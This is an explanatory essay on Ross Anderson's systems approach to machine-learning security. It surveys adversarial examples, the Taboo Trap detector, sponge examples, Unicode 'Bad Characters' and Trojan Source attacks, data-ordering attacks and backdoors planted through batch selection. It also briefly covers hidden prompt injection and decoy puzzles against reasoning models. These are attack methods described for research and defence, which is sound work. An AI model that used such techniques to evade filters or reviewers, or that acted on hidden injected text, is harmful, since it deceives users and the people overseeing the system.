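# Ross Anderson on machine learning security and attacks on the system around the model

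## Anderson's argument and the research on robust models

Ross Anderson (1956–2024) was professor of security engineering at Cambridge and Edinburgh. He studied how real systems such as payment cards, prepayment meters and medical records fail, and in his last years he and his students turned to machine learning. In *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he described his discipline as building systems that "remain dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance". He applied this view to machine learning, arguing that a computer system with a neural network inside it is still a computer system, and that attackers will go for its weakest part, which may not be the network. Most academic work on the security of machine learning has focused more narrowly on stopping small changes to an input from fooling the model.

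Security engineers classify harms by which of three goals they violate: integrity (the system gives correct results), confidentiality (it protects its secrets) and availability (it answers in time). All three apply to a trained model. Getting a scam past a spam filter violates integrity, recovering patient records by querying a medical classifier violates confidentiality, and tying up a translation service with one hard-to-process sentence violates availability.

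Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, such as its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. The black-box attacker's disadvantage is smaller than it sounds, because attacks often transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and then use that attack on the real target. The attacker can also develop an attack by querying the target directly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of the field, that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

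### The robustness problem

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. By 2004, spammers were doing something similar by varying a few words to confuse the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups, one led by Christian Szegedy and the other by Battista Biggio, independently found a general method for creating adversarial examples. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each part of the input, and then changes the input in the direction that increases the error. Szegedy's group showed that changes too small for people to see could make deep image classifiers give wrong answers.

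The problem soon took a standard mathematical form. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters, and let the loss $L$ be a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation $d$, no larger than a limit $e$, that maximises the loss:

$$\max_{\|d\| \le e} L(\theta, x + d, y)$$

The double bars stand for some measure of size. A common choice is the largest change to any single pixel, with $e$ set at 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. In this literature, robustness is a model's ability to give the right answer for every $d$ within the limit.

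Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), placed the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|d\| \le e} L(\theta, x + d, y) \Big]$$

The defender wants the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the worst-case loss, averaged over the data. Training alternates between two steps. First, projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the perturbation $d$ by small amounts to raise the loss, and moves $d$ back inside the limit whenever it goes outside. Then stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, makes small corrections to $\theta$ computed on randomly drawn batches of data, using the perturbed inputs in place of the originals.

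Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst $d$ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even though changing $\theta$ also changes which $d$ is worst. In practice, PGD finds a bad $d$ without proof that it is the worst one, so the trained model comes without a guarantee.

This method, adversarial training, is one of three defences that Vassilev and colleagues consider to have held up. The others are formal verification and randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times to certify how far the input can move before the prediction changes. Adversarial training and smoothing reduce accuracy, and verification takes a lot of computation. Most other proposed defences have done poorly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published ones by tailoring an attack to each.

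Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that even the "toy" problem of small bounded perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the move to large language models has made things worse. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes and $d$ stays within the limit. There is no such test for a chatbot, because "harmful" output has no formal definition and a prompt has no natural size limit. Text is also discrete, which makes gradients much less useful, and the best attacks often come from people trying things by hand. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an attack worked, but attackers can fool the judge too. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers can't repeat earlier experiments. In the title of the version in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they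 state that adversarial machine learning for language models "Is Not Making Any Progress".

### Anderson's position

Anderson set out his view most fully in *Taking Stock*, a chapter of the third edition of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020). He listed at least four types of attack on a machine learning system:

- An attacker can poison the training data, as Twitter users did in 2016 when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.
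- An attacker can go for the integrity of a model in use, for example with adversarial examples.
- An attacker can go for confidentiality, by sending probe inputs and building a working imitation from the answers, or by extracting training data that the model has memorised.
- An attacker can deny service with inputs that take as long as possible to process.

Research on robustness deals with part of the second item.

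Anderson's advice was to "take a systems security approach and look at the problem end-to-end". He meant measures web developers already knew, such as cleaning inputs before use, hiring people to attempt break-ins, giving outsiders a way to report flaws, and shipping fixes. He also wanted engineers to learn from twenty years of work on card fraud, spam and network intrusion. He offered the work on intrusion as a warning, since machine learning had done poorly against real intruders. Training data was scarce, mistakes had serious consequences, and the systems could not cope with novel attacks. Anderson thought the underlying problem was that machine learning blurs the boundary between code and data. Whoever supplies the data can then influence what the system does, and people will game it.

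Anderson sharpened the point in the abstract of *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, a talk at Edinburgh on 17 June 2021. He called for less emphasis on "secure" classifiers (his inverted commas) and more on "secure systems that use ML classifiers as components". His slides for a talk that September with the same title extended the argument to the pipeline, meaning everything a model passes through from data collection and training to compilation and use. He pointed out that large training sets often belong to different departments or firms and reach the data centre over third-party delivery networks. In a post on his group's blog, *Light Blue Touchpaper*, he wrote that defences would usually have to work at the level of the system, and that "situational awareness", a system's ability to detect whether it is under attack, would probably matter a lot.

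The two approaches differ on four counts:

| | Research on robust models | Anderson and his colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker targets | The trained model, through its input | Any part of the pipeline, including data, text encoding, hardware and compiler |
| What the attacker can reach | The input, within the limit $e$, often with full knowledge of the model | Whatever a real user, supplier or intruder could touch, sometimes without seeing the model |
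| Which goal suffers | Integrity | Integrity, confidentiality or availability |
| Where the defence sits | Mostly in the model's parameters | Around the model as well: input checks, alarms, extra sensors, limits on computing time |

The second row matters most. The attacker in the robustness literature can change almost nothing, though it may know everything. Anderson's attacker may know very little but can attack things that the formula above takes for granted, such as the order in which training batches arrive, the program that turns text into numbers, and the chip that does the arithmetic. The formula has no symbol for any of these, so a proof that a model withstands every $d$ smaller than $e$ gives no protection against attacks on them.

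### The Taboo Trap

The team first proposed a defence. Bosch, which makes vision systems for cars, funded much of the work, and making an image classifier robust also makes it less accurate, which was a practical worry. In his slides, Anderson asked: if attacks are possible but rare and hard to scale, why not just detect them and raise an alarm?

Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, including Anderson, built a detector on this idea in *The Taboo Trap* (2018). It relies on activations, the numbers that units inside a network pass to one another. The team ran the training data through the network, recorded the highest activation in each layer for each input, and used these maxima to set a threshold for every layer. They then retrained the network with an added penalty for exceeding the thresholds, so that it learned to process ordinary inputs while staying below them. When the network is in use,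 any activation above its layer's threshold breaks a "taboo" and sets off an alarm. The method assumes that an adversarial example will push the network into states that ordinary inputs never produce.

The results depended heavily on the attack. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the team first tried the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. With a large perturbation (0.8), the trap caught 99% of adversarial examples, about as many as the rival detectors MagNet and SafetyNet. The trap needed no extra arithmetic, while MagNet added 20% to the classifier's workload and SafetyNet added more than 2,000%. False alarms stayed below 1%. With a perturbation of 0.02, the trap caught only 7% of the inputs that fooled the network, though the network still read 90% of the altered digits correctly.

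The trap did much worse against DeepFool, an attack that moves step by step towards the nearest decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs a classifier puts in one class from those it puts in another. It caught 14% of DeepFool's adversarial examples, while MagNet caught all of them and SafetyNet, which had trained on DeepFool's output, caught 82% to 92%. Shumailov and colleagues accepted that iterative attacks could break their defence. They wanted it to stop low-effort attacks at scale on devices with little computing power.

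The team also borrowed an idea from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. In the Taboo Trap, the key can be the choice of which activations to restrict and to what range. A manufacturer could sell two products with the same classifier and different taboos, and an attack developed on one might set off the alarm in the other. With three different keys, the digit network detected 94%, 92% and 61% of PGD attacks, and 1%, 12% and 6% of DeepFool attacks. The detection rates changed with the key, but none of these keys would have done much to stop a strong attacker.

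This evidence is weak by the standards of robustness research, because the team used stock attacks from a public software library and did not try an attack designed to fool the classifier while staying under the thresholds. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already bypassed ten other detection methods in 2017, and Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as defending against them. Anderson's alarm does not avoid the robustness problem if the attacker is determined and well informed.

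How much this matters depends on who is attacking. The same NIST publication describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. This partly supports Anderson's hunch that real attackers use low-effort methods, although the Taboo Trap's tests did not include cropping or blurring either.

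Anderson's team published a certifiable version of the idea in 2020. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) treats that version as an early example of certified detection. Any input the 2020 version flags is certain to be adversarial, but it may miss others. The 2026 method instead guarantees that it will refuse every adversarial example within the limit, though it also refuses some harmless inputs. Which is better depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm does more harm.

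### Earlier calls for a wider view

Anderson did not invent the systems view of machine learning, and he doesn't claim to in his textbook, *Security Engineering*. When he advises readers to sanitise inputs, test, disclose and update, he cites *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020; his reference 659), which had come out only weeks before.

That team, from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not fix them. They also found that attackers rarely succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, so a lockout after several suspicious inputs is worthwhile. They named as forerunners Justin Gilmer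 and colleagues, who had concluded in 2018 that no realistic attack requires an imperceptible perturbation, and Nicolas Papernot, who in the same year assessed machine learning against a list of security design principles from 1975.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had raised the supply chain problem earlier still, by considering a customer who pays someone else to train a model. The trainer can return a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input pattern called the trigger. Gu and colleagues built a classifier for US road signs that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it bore a certain sticker. It lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, so a customer's normal tests would miss the backdoor. The backdoor survived when they retrained the model on Swedish signs, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. They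 expected backdoors to remain a problem even if adversarial examples were fixed, because neural networks are meant to pick out features of an input and act on them.

The two camps also shared people. Papernot co-authored the Anderson team's work on sponge examples (inputs made to use as much time or energy as possible), invisible characters and the order of training data. He had also helped to develop black-box attacks that use substitute models, and co-authored *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences by leading mainstream researchers. In his slides Anderson complained that machine learning enthusiasts ignore things that systems engineers have known for decades. This seems a fair criticism of many people who were building products in 2021, but rather unfair to the researchers. His team added working attacks on particular parts of the pipeline, including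 the random numbers used in randomised smoothing and the compiler that prepares a model for a processor.

### The case for the narrow problem

Researchers on robustness have two replies. One is that a narrow problem lets people measure progress. This argument doesn't assume that real attackers confine themselves to tiny perturbations. A model that fails against even those is not secure, and every team can compute the same score. Rando and colleagues argue that if the field can't solve carefully scoped formal problems, it has little hope of solving vaguer ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds a reason unrelated to attackers. Models that beat people on accuracy can drop to random guessing under perturbations that would barely affect a person, so robustness measures a side of machine learning that accuracy misses. This reply is reasonable, but by Rando and colleagues' own account,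 a decade of measurement mostly shows how little progress the field has made.

The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that securing everything around a model does not fix a model that errs on valid input. When a model misreads a stop sign with a few stickers on it, the sign is real, the camera works, nobody has tampered with the software or the chip, and an input check finds nothing malformed to reject. Evtimov and colleagues wanted systems to treat such stickers as invalid input, but conceded that validity is often ill-defined and that a model trained to filter inputs would probably have adversarial examples of its own.

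Anderson's answer was to depend less on the model. In *Taking Stock* he mentions a vision system for cars whose designers deliberately made it less sensitive, and so harder to spoof, and relied on radar and ultrasonic sensors to compensate. This works when the system has some independent source of evidence. A filter for abusive messages may have only the text, and then the rest of the system can't make up for a weak model.

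### What the NIST taxonomy covers

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy covers much of Anderson's wider list. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by harm to availability, integrity and privacy (the field's usual word for confidentiality), and add a class for the supply chain. They list energy-latency attacks, which include sponge examples, under availability. They also consider attackers who control source code, such as the random number generator or third-party libraries. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads.

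The NIST report notes that many AI systems are also open to attacks that look more like ordinary hacking, including attacks on the platforms they run on, but it leaves these to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Anderson's argument gives a reason to distrust this convenient division, because an attacker who tampers with the layers beneath a model can change its answers without touching its parameters or training data.

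## Inputs that slow the hardware or confuse the text encoding

Anderson's team published two attacks that exploit the layers around a model and require only the ability to send input to the system. One makes the hardware use far more time and energy than usual on a query. The other gives the software different text from what a person sees on the screen.

### Sponge examples

A neural network can need very different amounts of computation for two inputs of the same length. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) exploit this difference with an attack they first described in 2020. Engineers optimize chips and software for typical inputs, which does little for the worst ones and so widens the gap between the average case and the worst case. A sponge example is an input near the worst case. An attacker might send one to drain a phone's battery, tie up a server or delay a time-critical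 decision in a car.

In language models, the gap comes mainly from the number of tokens. A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces (tokens) from a fixed list of common words and word fragments. Familiar words usually become one token and rare ones several. In the paper's example, "Athazagoraphobia" (the fear of being forgotten) becomes four tokens: "ath", "az", "agor" and "aphobia". With one letter mistyped, as in "Athazagoraphpbia", it becomes seven. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" becomes sixteen, one for each character. All three strings are 16 characters long, so a limit on input length would affect them equally.

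Longer outputs also take more computation. A translation model generates one token at a time, and each step depends on all the input tokens and the output so far. With $n$ input tokens and $m$ output tokens, the work grows roughly as $n \times m$. Words that are split into more tokens raise $n$, and input that causes the model to keep generating text raises $m$.

Image classifiers usually take images of a fixed size, which leaves the attacker no tokens to multiply. There the gap comes from zeros. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that leaves fewer zeros makes such a chip do more work. An attacker with white-box access can look for one by minimising

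$$-\sum_{l} \|a_l\|_2$$

where $a_l$ stands for the activations in layer $l$. This pushes activations up across the whole network, and fewer of them end up at zero.

Gradients are of little use for text, so the team used an evolutionary search. It starts from a pool of random strings and measures how much time or energy the model uses to process each one. The tenth that use the most become parents. The search joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, changes some words at random, measures again and repeats. It works even for an attacker who can only time the responses.

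The results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the energy a graphics processor (GPU) used, as a multiple of the energy it used for natural text of the same size. These tests used a white-box search.

| Task | Input size | Random strings | Sponge examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 15 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
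| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| Translating English to French (2014 task) | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Translating English to German (2018 task) | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 |
| Translating English to Russian (2019 task) | 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 |

On the pronoun task, random gibberish, which requires no search, had half the effect of a sponge example. It had very little effect on translation into German, so the search must have found something that gibberish lacks, most likely strings that trigger very long outputs.

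An attacker who can neither inspect nor query the target has to reuse sponge examples made for another model, which then lose most of their effect. In the team's test, inputs that had raised a German translation model's GPU energy use 41-fold made three other translation models use 1.8 to 2.8 times their normal energy.

The most striking result came from Microsoft's Azure translator. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average, but the search found 50-character inputs that took up to 6 seconds. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters, and Azure gave them confidence scores above 0.9. The 6,000-fold slowdown compares the slowest crafted input with the average natural one, and such measurements are noisy. The team sometimes saw tenfold differences in energy and latency between two of its own similarly configured servers. But the search found much slower inputs in all four runs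 against Azure, even though the service seemed to cache earlier queries. The team told Microsoft, and together they then added sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation.

On vision models, the attack raised energy use by only 1% to 3% on a simulated chip, and the differences on a real GPU were too small to observe reliably. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, later traced the effect to large areas of flat colour in the sponge images. A network's filters respond to patterns, so on a flat image their outputs cluster tightly around zero. Batch normalisation then rescales these outputs and often shifts them slightly upwards. This can lift the whole cluster above zero, so ReLU no longer sets any of it to zero.

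An attacker can therefore skip the search and send nearly uniform noise, or choose photographs with plain surfaces. On ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, 59% of the values after ReLU were non-zero for ordinary photographs, compared with 67% for the original sponge images and 71% for nearly uniform noise. On a larger network, DenseNet-201, the noise did slightly worse than the original method. The attack on vision has become much easier to mount, but there is little sign that it does much more harm.

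### Designing for the worst case

Limiting the number of queries doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker makes each query use more time or energy and can send them at a normal rate. Shumailov and colleagues proposed limiting how much time or energy each query can use. Before deployment, the operator measures how much natural inputs use and sets a threshold. If a query exceeds it, the system stops and returns an error message. The same measurement can serve as an alarm, which Anderson thought was simpler to build than the Taboo Trap because the operator only has to monitor how long the classifier takes.

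Some honest users will also hit the cap and get the error message, because typing errors, technical vocabulary and rare names all produce more tokens. A generous threshold spares them but lets the attacker waste more computation.

A car can't respond to a slow vision system with an error message, so for real-time systems the team proposed designing for worst-case performance and, if necessary, providing a fallback. Where the worst case is 30 times the average, designing for it means paying for a lot of hardware that normally sits idle. As an example of a fallback, they cited draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. This is much better than a crash, but it still lets an attacker stop the car.

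Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so attackers have more scope to inflate their output. In *OverThink* (2025), Abhinav Kumar and colleagues planted decoy puzzles in text that such models consulted while answering a question. The models generated many more tokens and could still answer correctly, so a user might notice only the delay or the bill. A cap on output is harder to set for these models, because some legitimate questions need a lot of working.

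### Bad Characters

One way the team had slowed down a translator was to insert Chinese characters into Russian text, which any reader would notice. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) looked for changes that readers can't see, and found that these could alter a model's answers as well as its speed.

Computers store text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode, the dominant standard, assigns a number to each of more than 140,000 characters, including control characters that affect only how text appears. A display program follows the control characters and draws the result. A tokenizer usually works from the stored sequence, so a person and a model can receive different text from the same file. The team exploited this in four ways:

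- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen. A tokenizer may replace one with a marker for unknown text, or split a word in two around it.
- Lookalike letters, or homoglyphs, have different numbers but the same shape. When the team replaced a Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic "а", Google Translate gave the Russian for "father".
- Reordering controls exist so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear inside an English sentence. An attacker can store the digits 4321 and have them displayed as 1234. The sentence "Send money to account 1234" then came out in French with account 4321.
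- Deletion controls, such as the backspace, remove a neighbouring character from the display, but the model still processes it. They are harder to use in practice, because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard and the attacker has to submit the raw characters directly.

The team attacked eight models across five tasks: translation, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, picking out names, and classifying emotion. The models included Google Translate, Microsoft's translator, and Google's toxic-comment filter, Perspective. The team chose where to put the changes with an evolutionary search that used only the models' outputs.

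A single change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three changes made most of them useless. Five hidden deletions cut the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. Five changes also produced the specific wrong answer the team wanted in up to 80% of attempts on the contradiction task and 90% on names. Attacks developed on Google Translate also worked on Microsoft's translator, and vice versa.

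Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier or on the models that identify names and emotions, probably because the tokenizers ignored those characters or the training data had included them. The tests of commercial systems were small, with 20 sentences for each translator and 50 for Perspective. On the contradiction task, ten hidden changes did about as much damage as older methods that misspell or replace words, but hidden changes give a reader no reason to suspect anything.

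Two months earlier, *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) had reported a similar attack that used only zero-width characters. Pajola and Conti hid the characters in hateful tweets and tested 12 commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Eleven were vulnerable, eight of them strongly. In one test, Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". Pajola and Conti described their target as the indexing stage, where software turns text into numbers, and complained that researchers had paid little attention to anything except the model.

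The two groups then worked together on *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023), which Anderson also co-authored, and used the same technique against search engines. For example, someone promoting a useless drug could write its name with hidden characters on a set of fake websites and in a social media post. A reader who copied the name from the post into a search engine would find mainly the fake sites, because no other pages contain that exact sequence. The attack worked on Google and Bing, and on their search chatbots at the time. Google had at least a partial defence, since it returned the right page most of the time for two of the three invisible characters tested.

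### A systems failure or an adversarial example

Boucher and colleagues called their inputs adversarial examples, and they found them in the familiar way, by searching for the most damaging change within a set limit. The change is hard to measure because an invisible character alters nothing on the screen, so a model could withstand every small visible change and still fail. The model may not even be making a mistake in the usual sense, since a translator that receives 4321 and writes 4321 has translated its input correctly.

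The location of the fix is a better guide to what kind of failure this is. Most of these attacks can be stopped before the text reaches the model, which makes them the kind of problem in the surrounding system that Anderson focused on. A program can strip out invisible characters, carry out the deletions, and put the text in the order in which it appears on the screen, without anyone retraining the model. Pajola and Conti also recommended checking the input. *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, the *Bad Characters* team's web page about the attack, compares it to SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form that fails to check for them.

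Lookalike letters are harder to handle because a Cyrillic "а" that is suspicious in "paypal" is normal in a Russian sentence. Unicode is also so large that a complete table of substitutions would be hard to compile. Stripping characters can damage legitimate text, since some scripts need invisible characters to keep letters from joining.

The team therefore tested a more general defence, which draws the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR). On the translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. It also lowered the model's score on ordinary translations by 6.2% on BLEU, a standard measure that compares a translation with a human one, because OCR sometimes misread clean text. Three of the four methods thus seem to exploit ordinary failures to clean the input, but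 cleaning only reduces the harder problem of lookalike letters.

### Trojan Source and the disclosure

The best evidence that the problem extends beyond machine learning came from compilers, which translate source code into something a computer can run. Boucher said in CyberWire's *Using bidirectionality override characters to obscure code* (2021) that after *Bad Characters* came out, the team wondered what else malicious encodings could break. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson used control characters that reorder displayed text to make a program look harmless to a human reviewer while the compiler read something else.

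Most programming languages reject stray control characters in the code itself but allow them in comments and quoted text. These characters can move text on the screen so that part of a comment looks like code, or live code looks like part of a comment. In one example, a Python function appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The word "return" seems to belong to a comment, but Python executes it, so the function stops early and Alice still has 100. The attack worked in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust. An attacker could use it to get a vulnerability past the reviewers of an open-source project and into every product that relies on the project.

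Before publishing, the team warned nineteen suppliers of software development tools about *Trojan Source* and four suppliers of large language-processing systems about *Bad Characters*. They wrote up the responses as a natural experiment in *Talking Trojan* (2022). Most of the affected development teams acted, some after prodding. The maintainers of Rust were keen to fix the problem at once, while Oracle, which maintains Java, considered it a matter for the makers of code editors. In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) reports patches to dozens of leading compilers, editors and code repositories after a 99-day embargo.

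The suppliers of language systems did much less. By the time Boucher and Anderson gave a talk on the disclosures in 2022, only Google had acted, though the team later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. Anderson's team offered three possible reasons. Data scientists may have a different culture from people who write in C, large models cost more and take longer to rebuild and test, and the press takes less interest in attacks on machine learning.

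Cost seems the weakest explanation, because a filter that strips invisible characters sits in front of the model and needs no retraining, although a careful supplier would still test it. Press interest is more plausible, since Anderson said that he and his colleagues had sought as much publicity as possible for *Trojan Source*. But four suppliers are a very small sample, and the flaws differed in severity. *Trojan Source* allowed hidden vulnerabilities in critical software, while the other flaw mostly caused bad translations and missed insults, so a company could reasonably have given *Trojan Source* priority, whatever its culture.

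Anderson told CyberWire that some large technology companies had done relatively poorly because they outsourced the handling of vulnerability reports. A contractor paid fixed sums for listed types of bug has no incentive to work on an unusual one. Three years later, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reported that AI companies differed widely in whether and how they acknowledged flaws specific to AI.

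### Hidden characters in current systems

Many current language models use tokenizers that can represent any sequence of bytes, so an unusual character no longer has to be replaced with a marker for unknown text. The model receives some extra tokens instead, and a capable model can often work out the intended word. A filter in front of it may be a smaller model with a different tokenizer, in which case the two can interpret the same message differently. An attacker can also use hidden characters to conceal a prompt injection from the user if the model can read them.

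Delivery networks don't necessarily remove such characters either. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes tests of spam filters using messages that contained invisible characters and lookalike letters. Both survived transmission over SMS and its successor RCS, and the altered messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

Coding assistants propose commands, and a person approves them by looking at the screen. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists *Trojan Source* among the threats to these tools. The command an operator approves with full administrator rights may differ from the one displayed.

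## Manipulated training order and random numbers

Sponge examples and hidden characters reach a finished model through its input. Anderson and his students also studied the random numbers a model depends on, first in training and later in tests of its robustness. Developers usually get these numbers from a software library, an operating system or a cloud provider, and rarely check them.

### Why the order of training data matters

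In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the training program shuffles the data and divides it into batches of perhaps 32 to 128 examples. For each batch in turn, it takes a small step by subtracting the gradient of the loss times the learning rate $\eta$ from the parameters $\theta$. An epoch is a full pass through the data, and training may take 100 or more epochs. One batch can give a misleading gradient, but on average the gradients of randomly drawn batches match the gradient of the whole dataset.

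If the program computed every gradient at the same starting point, the order of the batches would make no difference, because a sum is the same in any order. But each step moves $\theta$, and the program computes the next gradient from the new position. After $N$ batches with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the parameters are

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1) + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

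The first sum does not depend on the order of the batches, but the second does, because it multiplies each batch's curvature $\nabla^2 L_j$ (how fast its gradient changes) by the gradients of the batches before it.

An example with two batches and one parameter shows the effect. Batch A has the loss ½(θ−1)², with gradient θ−1, and batch B has the loss 1.5(θ+1)², with gradient 3(θ+1). Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. If A comes first, θ moves to 0.1 and then to −0.23. If B comes first, θ moves to −0.3 and then to −0.17. Without the order-dependent term, both orders would end at −0.2. The term is 0.01 × 3 × (−1) = −0.03 in the first case and 0.01 × 1 × 3 = +0.03 in the second. The difference is small, but training takes thousands of steps, and an attacker can try to make the differences add up.

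### The data-ordering attacks

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, described three ways to do this without altering any training example:

- Reordering changes the sequence of the batches and leaves their contents alone.
- Reshuffling moves individual examples between batches, but still uses each one once per epoch.
- Replacing lets the attacker repeat some examples and leave out others.

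The attacker's code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the program that draws the samples. It doesn't need access to the model. During the first epoch, it records the data, passes it through unchanged, and trains a small surrogate model on the same batches. From the second epoch on, it ranks the data by the surrogate's loss and delivers it in a harmful order, such as easiest first, hardest first, or alternating between the two extremes. The team used loss as a proxy for the order-dependent term because calculating that term directly would take too much computation, and examples with high loss usually have large gradients.

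Reshuffling should do more damage than reordering. Random batches resemble one another, so their sequence matters little, whereas batches sorted by difficulty pull the model in very different directions. The team made this precise for a simplified model with one parameter and normally distributed gradients. Sorting is then sure to increase the expected order-dependent term if

$$\frac{s}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m} - 1\right)$$

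where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients, and $M$ and $m$ are upper and lower bounds on the curvature. Reshuffling raises $s$ and leaves $\mu$ as it was.

The team tested the attacks on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred), and on AGNews, a set of news stories to sort by topic. The table shows each model's best accuracy on test data, with ranges across four harmful training orders.

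| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Batches reordered | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Batches reshuffled | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

The reshuffled image models did even worse than this suggests. They scored best in the first epoch, before the attack began, and then fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

A short attack can also do lasting damage. When the team manipulated only the tenth epoch and trained normally afterwards, reordered batches still left the model's accuracy about 3 percentage points lower at epoch 100. Batches that each contained a single class did the most harm. Like sponge examples, this attacks availability, but it wastes the developer's training time.

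Manipulated training order can also disrupt models other than neural networks. Shumailov and colleagues used SGD to fit a straight line to noisy points, taking one point at a time in order of error. The line's two parameters swung around the right values and never settled. With four points per batch, the swings shrank and the fit succeeded.

### How much of the damage comes from order

The results for reordering are weaker than they look. Reordering had almost no effect on AGNews. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker recorded the first epoch and replayed the same batches from then on. This also froze the random cropping and rotation that normally vary each photograph slightly each time the model sees it. When the team drew fresh batches each epoch and reordered those, accuracy stayed within 2 points of normal. On CIFAR-100, the drop in accuracy shrank from more than 20 points to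 about 3 at most.

Much of the original loss may therefore come from the frozen data. It is hard to tell how much, because the team did not run a control with frozen data in random order. The evidence for reshuffling is much better, because reshuffling still held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 35% or less with fresh data. These are single runs, and the team put the variation at 1 to 3 points for images and up to 15 for text.

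### A backdoor made from genuine images

The third attack, replacing, can plant a backdoor. An attacker normally does this by adding training images that carry a trigger and a false label. Shumailov and colleagues instead looked for genuine, correctly labelled images that would change the model's parameters in nearly the same way, so that the model never trained on the trigger. They computed the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce, then drew 300 random batches of genuine images and chose the one whose gradient was closest.

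The team inserted up to 20 such batches into each of ten epochs and then used 80 in a row, although most models needed only three to five. The best trigger, a flag-like pattern across the whole image, made the model give the attacker's chosen answer on 91% of test images with white-box access, plus or minus 13 points depending on the answer. The best black-box result was 68%, plus or minus 19. Attacks that altered the training data achieved over 99%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor.

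A second trigger, nine white lines, worked on only 34% of images at best with white-box access and 18% without. Chance would give 10%. For text, the team used a string of 50 commas, which worked on 69% of inputs with batches of 32 stories but only 5% with batches of 128.

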